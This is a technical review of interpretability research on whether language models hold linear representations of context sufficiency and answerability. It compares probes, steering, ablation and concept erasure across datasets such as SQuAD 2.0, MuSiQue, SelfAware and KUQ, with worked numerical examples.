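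If the scores for sufficient and insufficient contexts are bell-shaped with equal spread, the 77% accuracy of Llama's recalibrated SQuAD 2.0 direction on MuSiQue corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.85, close to what the logistic probes achieve in the newer models. The models and the versions of MuSiQue differ, so this comparison doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, but it makes it hard to argue that logistic probes for sufficiency generally fail to transfer.

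### Why the logistic probe lost more

The logistic probe of Lavi and colleagues did much worse on unseen datasets. Its direction, layer, regularisation and threshold could each be responsible, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The threshold alone could produce a gap of this size. In the earlier two-coordinate example, difference of means uses the weights (1, 1), and the covariance-corrected probe, which stands in for logistic regression, uses (0.25, 4). If the second, quieter coordinate is 0.5 lower for every example in a new dataset and nothing else changes, each probe ranks the examples exactly as well as before. But with the old halfway thresholds, recall on unanswerable questions falls from 85% to 52% for the corrected probe, and only from 69% to 60% for difference of means.

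These drops happen to resemble the reported 30.2% and 7.4%, although both directions are as good as before. The corrected probe has the larger drop because its large weight on the quiet coordinate magnifies a small shift there. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Llama or Gemma, but the recall figures can't rule it out.

The threshold also appears to affect the significance results. When the direction gets a new threshold and the logistic probe keeps its old one, the direction is significantly more accurate under a permutation test in 11 of the 12 off-diagonal cells for Llama and 10 of 12 for Gemma. When both keep their original thresholds, it is significantly more accurate in 7 of 12 for each model. The second comparison is fairer, and it still shows an advantage for the direction, though a much less consistent one.

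Luo and colleagues make a similar comparison with the same weakness. They trained a small network to edit Qwen2.5-7B's activations and, separately, a low-rank update to its weights, each to make the model judge sufficiency. On other datasets, the network lost 16 points of accuracy and the weight update lost 22, while the direction lost 2.3. They take this as evidence that a trained judgement picks up features of the dataset it was trained on. That may well be so, but they adjusted the direction's threshold for each test dataset and did not adjust the trained versions.

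A logistic probe's threshold can fail even when its ranking is still informative. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, probes fitted to other kinds of unanswerable question flagged none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions in Qwen3.5-9B and Granite-4.1-8B. Yet the rankings within individual datasets beat chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset tested.

The layer is another possible explanation, because the directions came from middle layers and the logistic probe may have used the last one. Lavi and colleagues also don't report the strength of the L2 penalty. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tunes the penalty by cross-validation and uses one layer for all datasets, so either choice could help explain its better transfer. For other properties, Sadeghi and Becker found that the strength of the covariance correction, which the penalty also controls, makes a large difference even on new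 examples from the same dataset.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* compares the directions found by difference of means and logistic regression at the same layer and by AUROC, so neither the layer nor the threshold can explain a difference between them. Its probes classify medical answers as correct or incorrect, so this is only indirect evidence about context sufficiency. Difference of means was clearly better only on the style furthest from the training text. The logistic probe's AUROC fell by 0.12 on one other exam dataset and by 0.21 on another, so a change of dataset can worsen a probe's ranking as well as its threshold.

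The threshold probably explains a good part of the gap, but this evidence doesn't show that it explains all of it. Testing this directly would take little compute. The test would involve fitting both kinds of probe to the same examples at the same layer in Llama and Gemma, varying the penalty, and reporting AUROC as well as accuracy after giving each probe a new threshold.

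## Testing the probe on other kinds of unanswerable question

SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue differ in many ways, but in both of them a question is unanswerable because the passage lacks the answer. A probe that had found a general concept of sufficiency should also respond when the information is missing for another reason. *Knowing When Not to Answer* calls that reason the ground of unanswerability and distinguishes three:

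- The passage omits something. The paragraph on conservation law describes the 1937 whaling treaty but doesn't name it.
- The question omits something. A maths problem asks for (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) and never defines the operation ⊗.
- Nobody knows the answer. An example is "Did we invent math or discover it?"

A model should abstain on all these kinds of unanswerable question, so a benchmark of behaviour can group some of them together. *AbstentionBench* (2025), for instance, has a single criterion for an underspecified context or question. But a model could represent an undefined operation and an open philosophical question quite differently and still respond to both in the same way.

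The ⊗ problem comes from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on SUM, the set of edited maths problems. The models correctly abstained on only 17% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) to 54% (Qwen3-14B) of the unanswerable problems. By the end of the models' reasoning, linear probes fitted to their activations usually classified more than 80% of problems correctly as answerable or unanswerable. The same kind of gap between activations and behaviour therefore exists in maths, but these results don't show whether the same direction is involved.

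### Passage directions on questions without a passage

Lavi and colleagues tested the directions they had fitted to the four passage datasets on two other datasets, SelfAware and CREPE. SelfAware mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that have no settled answer, for example because they are philosophical or subjective. CREPE consists of questions from online forums, some of which rest on a false presupposition. Asking why goldfish forget everything after three seconds would be an example, since they don't. Questions with a false presupposition don't fit neatly under any of the three grounds, because no additional fact would make them answerable as they stand.

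| Direction fitted on | SelfAware F1, original threshold | SelfAware F1, new threshold | CREPE F1, original threshold | CREPE F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 46.0 | 61.9 |
| RepLiQA | 54.1 | 78.7 | 36.9 | 61.2 |
| Natural Questions | 56.7 | 74.3 | 42.7 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | 46.0 | 71.3 | 35.6 | 59.1 |

Lavi and colleagues don't say which of their two models produced these scores, and they give no baseline. If the scores are macro-F1, like the paper's other averages, a coin toss would score about 50 on a balanced dataset and 47 on one where a quarter of the questions are unanswerable, roughly the share in CREPE. With the original thresholds, the directions are therefore close to useless on both datasets. With new thresholds, they do fairly well on SelfAware but only a little better than guessing on CREPE. The need for new thresholds isn't surprising, because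 the directions came from prompts with a passage and these questions have none.

No question in SelfAware comes with a passage that contains its answer, so a direction that registered only whether the passage contains the answer couldn't separate the two classes. These directions evidently respond to something broader, which might be whether a question can be answered in general or something much simpler in how the questions are worded.

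*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured how well a question's wording alone predicts whether it is answerable. On SelfAware, probes fitted to five instruction-tuned models of 2 to 14 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, while a bag-of-words classifier given only the questions reached 0.87. On CREPE, where both classes come from the same Reddit forum, the bag-of-words classifier scored 0.59, logistic probes scored 0.69 to 0.73, and difference-of-means probes scored 0.74 to 0.78. Most of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware therefore seems to come from that dataset rather than from unanswerability in general.

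Some of the signal does transfer to other kinds of unanswerable question, though. Wagner's SelfAware probes scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, higher than a word classifier trained on CREPE itself. Wagner also wrote factual questions about real and invented countries, using the same templates for both, so that the questions share no vocabulary with SelfAware's unanswerable ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested this way, the SelfAware probe scored 0.76 on the country questions, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. These scores are moderate, but the wording of one dataset can't easily explain them.

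Wagner also tested whether the direction simply tracks how likely the model is to be wrong. Wagner fitted probes to unanswerable questions and to answerable ones that the model got right, leaving out the answerable ones it got wrong. The probes scored the left-out questions much like the other answerable ones, and separated them from the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. Wagner concludes that the model's representation groups the answerable questions together, whether or not the model can answer them. That may be right, but SelfAware's answerable questions also share a source, so a probe that had learned to recognise the source would give the same result.

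### Features and probes fitted to SQuAD 2.0

Heindrich and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders would find a more general direction than a probe does. Such an autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths f from an activation h and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = σ(W_e h + b_e)

h ≈ W_d f + b_d

Here σ sets weak features to zero, and the matrices W and offsets b come from training. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features and uses no answerability labels. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one concept, whereas a probe's direction may mix several. The autoencoders in this study have about 131,000 features.

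Heindrich and colleagues searched the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 for single features whose strength separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 examples. They also fitted linear probes to the same examples, then tested the features and the probes on four other datasets.

| Dataset | Unanswerable example | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | "Where was the arrest?", with a passage that mentions an arrest but no place | The passage |
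| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question with the passage from a similar example | The passage |
| Equations | n = 17 and u = 38, find n × t | The question |
| Celebrities | The age of "Tania Scott", a made-up actor | Whether the model knows of the person |

On SQuAD 2.0 itself, the probe at layer 31 reached an accuracy of about 0.9, and the best features reached about 0.8. On other datasets, neither method was reliably better. The probe and several features did well on the equations, and a few features matched the probe on IDK. The features did badly on BoolQ, and the probe did badly on the celebrities, where a few features did well. Combining up to five features raised accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 but didn't improve on the best single feature elsewhere.

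The SQuAD 2.0 features worked better on equations, where the question omits a value, than on BoolQ, whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason as those in SQuAD 2.0. The way the examples were constructed may therefore matter as much as the reason they are unanswerable. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the BoolQ data are of lower quality, and features found on BoolQ also transferred worse.

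The celebrity result is not really a failure for a context-sufficiency probe. The "articles" about Gerard Butler and Tania Scott each say only that the person is a great actor. Neither gives an age, so under the text-based definition both contexts are insufficient and the probe should treat them alike. Heindrich and colleagues define answerability as a model's ability to recognise whether it can answer, including from memory, and the probe does fail by that definition.

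They also fitted the linear probe ten times, each time to a different random sample of SQuAD 2.0. The resulting directions were very similar to each other, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot. The two findings are compatible, as a small example shows. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class. In the training data, the classes differ by 2 on the first coordinate and not at all on the second. Two training samples give the weights (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), where the small second weights are just sampling noise. The directions are 23 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.92. If the scores follow bell curves,

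AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation of the scores))

and both probes reach 0.92 on new examples from the same dataset. Now suppose that in another dataset the classes differ by 5 on the second coordinate and not on the first. The first probe scores 0.76 there and the second scores 0.24. The training data determine the direction well enough for their own purposes, but the small part they leave undetermined can decide the result elsewhere. A single transferred score from a single training sample is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

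### Six datasets with three grounds

*Knowing When Not to Answer* gives the broadest comparison. It uses logistic probes in all six of its models and two datasets for each of three reasons a question can be unanswerable. The unanswerable examples in SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue have passages that omit something needed for the answer, while those in SUM and UMWP (a set of maths word problems) have questions that do. Those in SelfAware and KUQ are "known unknowns", questions that nobody can answer, which in KUQ cover the future, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactuals. Each dataset has 600 examples, half of them unanswerable, except SUM, which has 568.

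| Datasets | Grounds | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, both ways | Same | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, both ways | Same | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, both ways | Different | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths and MuSiQue, both ways | Different | 0.17–0.90 |
| From SelfAware to SUM | Different | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transfer within one kind of unanswerable question in every model. Transfer between maths and passages depends on the model and the choice of layer, and in the worst case the ranking is strongly reversed. Probes fitted to SelfAware score about 0.995 on SelfAware itself, but on SUM they do no better than guessing, or barely better.

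The SelfAware probe may not have learned much about "nobody knows", so this result may not show that models represent it separately from "something is missing". A TF-IDF classifier reaches 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, because both datasets take their answerable questions from collections of factual trivia and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere. A probe could reach 0.995 largely by distinguishing trivia from philosophy, which wouldn't help it with a maths problem.

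KUQ can't resolve this, because it has the same flaw. A TF-IDF classifier trained on either KUQ or SelfAware scores 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, so vocabulary alone could explain good transfer between them. The results for transfer from KUQ to SUM are also less clear than those from SelfAware to SUM. At the layers chosen using all six datasets, the AUROC is at most 0.65 in five of the six models, but at the layers chosen using four datasets, it is above 0.65 in three of them.

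(SUM isn't a pure example of its ground either. According to Liu and colleagues, its unanswerable problems include some with unrealistic conditions or unrelated objects, as well as those with missing or ambiguous information.)

### Removing what the words predict

One way to test the vocabulary explanation is to remove from each activation whatever the words could have predicted. Let t be the TF-IDF vector of a question and h its activation. Linear regression on the training examples gives a matrix B and an offset a that predict h from t as well as possible, and the probe then uses only the remainder:

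r = h − (B t + a)

On SelfAware, probes fitted to the remainder still reach 0.81 to 0.92. *Knowing When Not to Answer* also finds that probes reach an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the examples that the word classifier gets wrong. Individual words therefore don't account for everything the probes detect.

| Model | SelfAware to SUM, full activations | SelfAware to SUM, remainder only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 |
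| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Transfer improves in all six models and becomes quite good in three. In at least those three, the probe seems to have scored near chance on SUM because it had learned vocabulary cues, which hid a signal that carries over to maths. This is the best evidence in the study that the two grounds share something.

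A further planned test used the prediction that, if "nobody knows" has its own representation, a SelfAware probe should transfer better to KUQ than to maths. All six models passed, but the rule compared transfer between SelfAware and KUQ after removing word information with transfer to maths before removing it. This was uneven because the removal itself improves transfer to maths. When word information is removed from both sides, only four models pass, Qwen3.5-9B by just 0.02. In Gemma-4-12B the order is clearly reversed, with 0.72 between SelfAware and KUQ and 0.86 from SelfAware to maths.

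The removal may take out too little or too much. It removes only what a weighted sum of individual words can predict, so a probe could still detect that a question sounds philosophical from the way its words combine. It may also remove genuine information, since a word like "will" is a legitimate clue that a question is about the future. It would be better to use known unknowns that differ from answerable questions in only a word or two, like the minimal pairs in MuSiQue, but the authors didn't have such a set.

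### Angles between the directions

*Knowing When Not to Answer* compares the directions themselves. For each ground, the direction δ is the difference between the mean activations of unanswerable and answerable examples. The paper measures the angle between the known-unknowns direction and the plane containing the maths and passage directions, then subtracts the angle between the maths and passage directions. If this gap is positive, the known-unknowns direction is further from the other two than they are from each other.

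With SQuAD 2.0 as the passage dataset, the gap is 5 to 16 degrees across the six models. Although two random halves of the same dataset give directions 14 to 29 degrees apart, bootstrap intervals for the gap exclude zero in every model. The comparison is slightly biased against finding a gap, because a direction's angle to a plane is never larger than its angle to either of the two directions that span the plane. If the three directions were all 84 degrees apart, the gap would be about −2 degrees.

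Two changes remove the gap. Replacing SQuAD 2.0 with MuSiQue reverses it in both Gemma models. The other change is whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Without it, a few directions with very large variance can dominate an angle. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the cosine between two mean differences after whitening is

cos = δ₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ₂ / √(δ₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ₁ × δ₂ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ₂)

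*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) also uses this formula, to remove overlap caused only by the uneven spread of activations. It estimates Σ from 600 activations and, like Sadeghi and Becker, adds a small constant to the variance of every coordinate.

After whitening, the gaps in *Knowing When Not to Answer* lie between −2.4 and +1.4 degrees. None is significantly positive and three are significantly negative. The paper leaves open whether known unknowns have a separate direction, which seems right. Three equally distant directions can produce a gap of −2 degrees, so a gap of that size doesn't mean that known unknowns are especially close to the other grounds. Whitening removes the evidence that known unknowns differ from the other two grounds, but it doesn't show that all three share a direction.

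### Why an angle can't settle the question

The angle between two datasets' mean differences can be large even when the datasets share the same unanswerability direction, because each mean difference also includes any cue that correlates with the label. Suppose the shared direction contributes a vector of length 1 to each mean difference, and each dataset has its own unrelated cue that contributes a vector of length 2, orthogonal to the shared direction and to the other dataset's cue. The cosine between the mean differences is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, an angle of 78 degrees.

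Two datasets can also give similar probe directions when their unanswerability directions differ. Suppose the unanswerability directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and the datasets share a cue of length 3 perpendicular to both, such as the difference between trivia and philosophy questions. The cosine between the probe directions is then 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees. SelfAware and KUQ could have similar directions for this reason.

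The angle between two fitted probes' weights can also be large when the probes give nearly the same scores. Suppose one probe has the weights (1, 0) and another has (1, 5), and the activations have a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The weights are 79 degrees apart, but the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.999.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, propose a cosine that accounts for this:

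cos = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂ / √(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁ × w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on data with covariance Σ. It uses Σ where the formula for mean differences uses Σ⁻¹, because weights rescale inversely to activations. For discriminant weights, w = Σ⁻¹δ, the two formulas give the same number.

The weighted cosine between a transferred probe and one fitted to the new dataset explained at least 93% of the variation in the transferred probe's AUROC there in every setting, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%. The comparison covered 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, in Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The relationship is weaker for difference-of-means probes, at 79% in the one setting tested. Calculating the weighted cosine requires labels from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can measure transfer directly,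 so it is mainly useful here for showing how little the ordinary cosine reveals about transfer.

Weak transfer is more informative than the angle between two probe directions, but it doesn't prove that no general direction exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes fitted to ordinary true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to please the user. A probe fitted to all the kinds of data together did well on every one of them, so a general direction did exist, even though training on one kind of data hadn't found it.

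The success of joint training doesn't prove there is one concept either. A probe with thousands of coordinates can add together several directions that each work for one kind of data, and the sum will work for all of them. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility and also find directions that work for only one kind. A stricter test is to leave one ground out of the training data. *Knowing When Not to Answer* did this with SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware. These are the AUROCs for five of the six models.

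| Model | Maths left out | Passages left out | Known unknowns left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

A probe trained only on maths problems and questions without passages ranks SQuAD 2.0 questions very well by answerability. This suggests a signal shared by more than one kind of unanswerable question, particularly by maths problems and passages with missing information. However, the scores are biased upward because each comes from the layer that worked best on the kind of question left out of training.

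Directions can also be far apart and still share something that affects the model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions that share a template. One pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies which film. Another asks who wrote a real novel or an invented one. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for ambiguous questions and for missing knowledge have a cosine of 0.16. Yet subtracting the ambiguity direction while the model ran also made it abstain less on questions about invented things. It hardly changed how often the model refused harmful requests, so it didn't just make the model less able to decline in general.

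Models may well have several related signals rather than one. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) finds several different linear directions that predict a similar property, whether the model's answer will be correct.

### When the information arrives over several turns

In conversation, a question can start out unanswerable and become answerable as the user adds details. To test whether a probe detects the change, *Knowing When Not to Answer* built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one piece at a time. In one, the user says how many trays of muffins she made, then how many muffins each tray holds, the price of a muffin, and finally that she gave a quarter of them away. The model can work out how much money she raised only after the last piece. The tasks also include writing short programs and writing sentences from data. At each of 1,661 points across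 the conversations, the user has given either enough information to complete the task or too little.

The paper applies the frozen probes from the single-prompt datasets to these points in the four smaller models. In three of the four, the probes scored 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers. At best they did about as well as chance, and at worst they ranked sufficient conversations as less sufficient than incomplete ones. Only the first layer or two gave reasonable scores, of 0.77 to 0.85, and the paper attributes part of that to surface cues. In 74 to 98% of conversations, the frozen probe classified the information as sufficient too soon, typically by one or two turns.

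The ranking may be reversed because part of the probe's score rises as a conversation gets longer. Later turns are much more likely to be sufficient in these conversations, so such a rise would help reverse the ranking. This could happen if the direction responds partly to difficulty or to the amount of text, but the study doesn't establish the cause. In comparisons limited to points at the same turn number, the frozen probes scored 0.51 to 0.79, which suggests a weak signal at most.

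The mean-difference direction for conversations is also 57 to 81 degrees away from the space spanned by the single-prompt directions. The angle would prove little by itself, but it is consistent with the failure to transfer. The model's own replies, which are in the prompt by the later turns, explain only a little of the difference. Removing them in Granite-4.1-8B reduced the angle from 81 to 79 degrees and raised the frozen probe's best score from 0.79 to 0.83.

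New probes fitted to the conversations reach an AUROC of about 0.93, but so does a score based only on how far through the conversation a turn is. At a fixed turn number, the new probes average 0.79 to 0.81, and a TF-IDF classifier that uses only the user's text gets 0.79. The activations do contain information about whether the user has said enough, but the probes haven't been shown to extract anything that isn't already available from the user's words.

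## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can transfer well between datasets even if the rest of the network doesn't use the probe's direction. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs and see how its replies change. Most experiments on context sufficiency have added the direction, which makes models abstain more. Few have removed it, although removal better tests whether the model depends on it.

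### Decoding, steering and ablation

Let h be the activation at the probe's layer and token, and let v be a direction of length one that points towards "unanswerable". There are three tests:

- Decoding computes the score h · v and checks how well it separates the classes. The model runs as usual.
- Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the push.
- Directional ablation replaces h with h − (h · v)v.

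Steering moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation moves each one by the amount needed to make its score zero, since (h − (h · v)v) · v = h · v − h · v = 0. If two questions score 1.5 and 0.3, steering with α = −2 gives −0.5 and −1.7, which are still 1.2 apart. Ablation gives 0 for both, so later layers can no longer use v at that place to distinguish the questions.

| Test | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves open |
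|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A weighted sum of the activation predicts the label | The information may be there in a form that this direction misses |
| Steering | Later layers respond to a push of that size along v | The push may be too small, or in the wrong place |
| Ablation | The model's reply depended on the component along v | The model may hold the same information somewhere else |

The last entry matters a lot in practice. Suppose a model stores "the answer is missing" twice, as a 1 in each of two coordinates, and abstains whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Suppose also that the probe has found only the first coordinate, so v = (1, 0).

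| Question | Intervention | Activation | Sum | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | None | (1, 1) | 2 | Abstains |
| Answerable | None | (0, 0) | 0 | Answers |
| Answerable | Steering, α = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | Abstains |
| Unanswerable | Ablation of v | (0, 1) | 1 | Abstains |
| Unanswerable | Ablation of both coordinates | (0, 0) | 0 | Answers |

Decoding and steering both succeed here, but ablating v changes nothing, even though the model uses the first coordinate. Ablating a difference-of-means direction instead would remove both copies, because that direction would point along both coordinates. This wouldn't work if the second copy were at another token or if a later layer recomputed it from the passage. Researchers therefore often ablate a direction at every token and layer, which makes it harder to attribute a negative result to a remaining copy.

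A positive result can mislead too, because a score of zero isn't always neutral. The thresholds that Lavi and colleagues found for Gemma-3-12B-IT, for example, are all in the tens of thousands. Setting the score to zero there would push every question far to the "answerable" side, so the ablation would really be a very strong negative push. It is safer to set the score to a typical value m:

h′ = h − (h · v − m)v

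This still makes the score the same for every question, but keeps it in the range that the later layers usually receive.

### How steering changes abstention

Lavi and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT with the directions they had fitted to their four passage datasets. They changed the activation at one layer and one token near the end of the prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was an abstention. (In a check of 50 replies, it agreed with the human label every time.) These are the average abstention rates at the two ends of the range they tried:

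| Questions | α = −2 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 19.4% | 96.8% |
| Answerable | 2.0% | 95.2% |

The later layers clearly respond to the direction. This is partly expected, because Lavi and colleagues chose each direction for how much it raised the probability of "un", the start of "unanswerable". They also measured these rates on the same validation examples they had used to choose the directions. Some other direction might have had a similar effect, and they don't report steering with random directions as a control.

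The size of the added vector is also unclear. In the paper's formula, α multiplies a unit vector. That is plausible for Llama, but Gemma's activations are thousands of times longer. Adding a vector of length 2 would change them by only about one part in 20,000, which could hardly move abstention from one extreme to the other. For Gemma, at least, α probably multiplies something much larger, such as the difference between the class means. If so, α = 2 would move an average answerable question to the average unanswerable one and the same distance beyond it.

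The paper's summary describes the results for negative α as "ablating" the direction v, but the experiment only subtracts a multiple of v from the activations. Ablation means projecting the direction out of the activations, which Lavi and colleagues never do. They project activations onto v only to classify questions. Subtraction leaves the two classes as far apart along v as before, so the experiment shows that a push in the negative direction makes the model answer, but not that the model normally relies on v to tell the classes apart. If it relied on v alone, a true ablation would make the abstention rates for answerable and unanswerable questions equal. With subtraction at α = −2, the rates still differ by 17 points.

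Itai and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B, using questions without a passage, and did include a control. Adding random vectors had no effect on abstention, so the model doesn't abstain just because its activations were disturbed. Adding their abstention directions made the model abstain more often, mostly in the middle layers. Steering in the early layers often made the text degenerate into repetition.

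They also compared the directions from their template pairs with directions fitted to classes from separate datasets. The template-pair directions had larger effects for all three causes of abstention they studied (ambiguity, missing knowledge and harmful requests), even though each came from only 64 pairs. We would expect this if directions fitted to separate datasets partly reflect irrelevant differences between the datasets. Minimal pairs may therefore give a better steering direction as well as a fairer test of the probe.

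Even a strong and specific effect doesn't establish what a direction means. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it is added. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Later layers can therefore respond to one direction in quite different ways at different strengths. Hewitt optimised the vectors for this behaviour, so a difference of class means may not behave the same way. Still, results at α = 2 may be weak evidence of what the model does with the much smaller differences between ordinary prompts.

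### Sufficiency or abstention

Lavi and colleagues found that at α = 2 the model abstains on 95.2% of the answerable questions, almost as often as on the unanswerable ones, even though the passages for the answerable questions still contain the answers. If the push had changed how well the model searches the passage, one would expect it to abstain less often on questions with a clear answer.

The position of the change also makes that explanation unlikely. A change near the end of the prompt can't affect the activations at the passage or the question, because both come earlier. It can only affect how the later layers use that information and what the model writes. The simplest conclusion is that the direction affects the decision to abstain. Itai and colleagues' results also suggest this, since adding their directions made Qwen3-4B abstain more on answerable questions too.

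However, the direction could represent the judgement "the passage lacks the answer", which a later layer turns into an abstention. Adding the direction would then make the model treat every passage as insufficient, and it would abstain equally often on both classes. Equal abstention rates therefore don't show whether the direction represents that judgement or triggers abstention directly. When both rates are near 100%, there is also little room for them to differ.

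To separate the two explanations, we need instructions that call for something other than abstention when the passage lacks the answer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent. The researchers applied the same steering at the same strength while four open-weight models either filled in a questionnaire about risk-taking or performed a risky task. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behavior in the task. For sufficiency, we could reuse the passage that wrongly places Hungerford in Ireland, with a model that correctly places it in the United Kingdom when given no passage. We would add the direction under each instruction and compare the replies.

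| Instruction | If the direction carries "the passage lacks the answer" | If the direction carries "abstain" |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the passage contains an answer | "No" | "Yes", or a refusal to say |
| Use the passage, but answer from memory if it contains no answer | "United Kingdom" | "Unanswerable" |
| Reply "blue" if the passage contains no answer, and "unanswerable" if it does | "Blue" | "Unanswerable" |

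The instruction to answer from memory gives the clearest test. A general tendency to say "no" could produce the expected reply to the yes-or-no question, but a push towards abstention seems unlikely to produce the correct country. The instruction with "blue" tests whether the direction merely promotes the word "unanswerable".

The experiment would need to check that the probe still separates answerable from unanswerable questions under each new instruction, because the activations at the end of the prompt may depend on the task. The push should be no larger than the natural difference between the classes, and a push of the same size in a random direction should have no comparable effect. Repeating the test at several layers would also be worthwhile, since a judgement about the passage might turn into a decision to abstain in the middle layers.

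With minimal pairs, one can avoid choosing α altogether. Let h_a be the activation for a question with a sufficient passage, and h_u the activation for the same question with an insufficient one. We replace h_a with

h′ = h_a + ((h_u − h_a) · v)v

so that the answerable version gets exactly the score of its unanswerable partner and stays the same in every other direction. If the model now abstains about as often as it does on the insufficient passages, v carries most of what normally makes the difference. If it rarely abstains, v is only a small part of the signal, however well large pushes work.

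Existing results suggest that the correct explanation is somewhere between the two. Lavi and colleagues' direction usually classified questions better than the model's own replies did, so it can't just record the model's final decision. If it were a pure measure of sufficiency that settled the decision, the replies would have been as accurate as the direction. It may be an early tendency towards abstention that reflects the passage and that later layers can still override.

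A direction that classifies answerability can be unrelated to whether the model abstains. An informal experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,369 questions from SelfAware, which come without a passage. A logistic probe classified answerability with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model abstained on 24.4% of the 1,032 unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions were essentially unrelated to answerability.

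The 780 unanswerable questions that the model answered scored slightly further towards "unanswerable" along a difference-of-means direction than the 252 on which it abstained, with averages of 1.82 and 1.47. The difference is too large to be chance. If the model decided by comparing this score with a threshold, the questions on which it abstained would have the higher average. A small language model judged the replies, humans checked only 15 of them, and SelfAware's unanswerable questions are easy to recognise by their wording. Still, the experiment is a good example of a direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions very well but doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

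### Removing the information

The closest thing to an ablation test for passage-based questions is an experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues from 2023. They didn't remove the component along a single probe's weights. Instead, they used linear concept erasure, which changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the label from them. With two classes, the method comes down to

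h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

where μ is the average of all the activations, δ is the difference between the class means and w = Σ⁻¹δ holds the covariance-corrected weights. In other words, it measures the label with the corrected weights and subtracts the result along the difference of means. Afterwards the two class means coincide.

They fitted the erasure to the last layer of Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0 and applied it as the model generated its first token. The F1 score of the model's replies for identifying unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. They also scored the replies more generously, keeping several candidates for each question and counting the model as abstaining if any candidate was an abstention. By this measure, F1 fell from 65.4 to 32.7.

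So the model's replies depended on the information, which neither a probe nor a push can show. We can't tell from F1 exactly how the behaviour changed. The model may have abstained less often, or on the wrong questions. On balanced data, a model that abstained on a random 23% of questions would also have an F1 of about 31.

Using the last layer limits the conclusion as well, because the activations there also reflect the reply the model is about to give. Erasing the difference between the classes there should therefore affect abstention whether or not the model has a separate representation of sufficiency. Erasing it in a middle layer would be more informative, particularly if the model still answered the answerable questions correctly afterwards.

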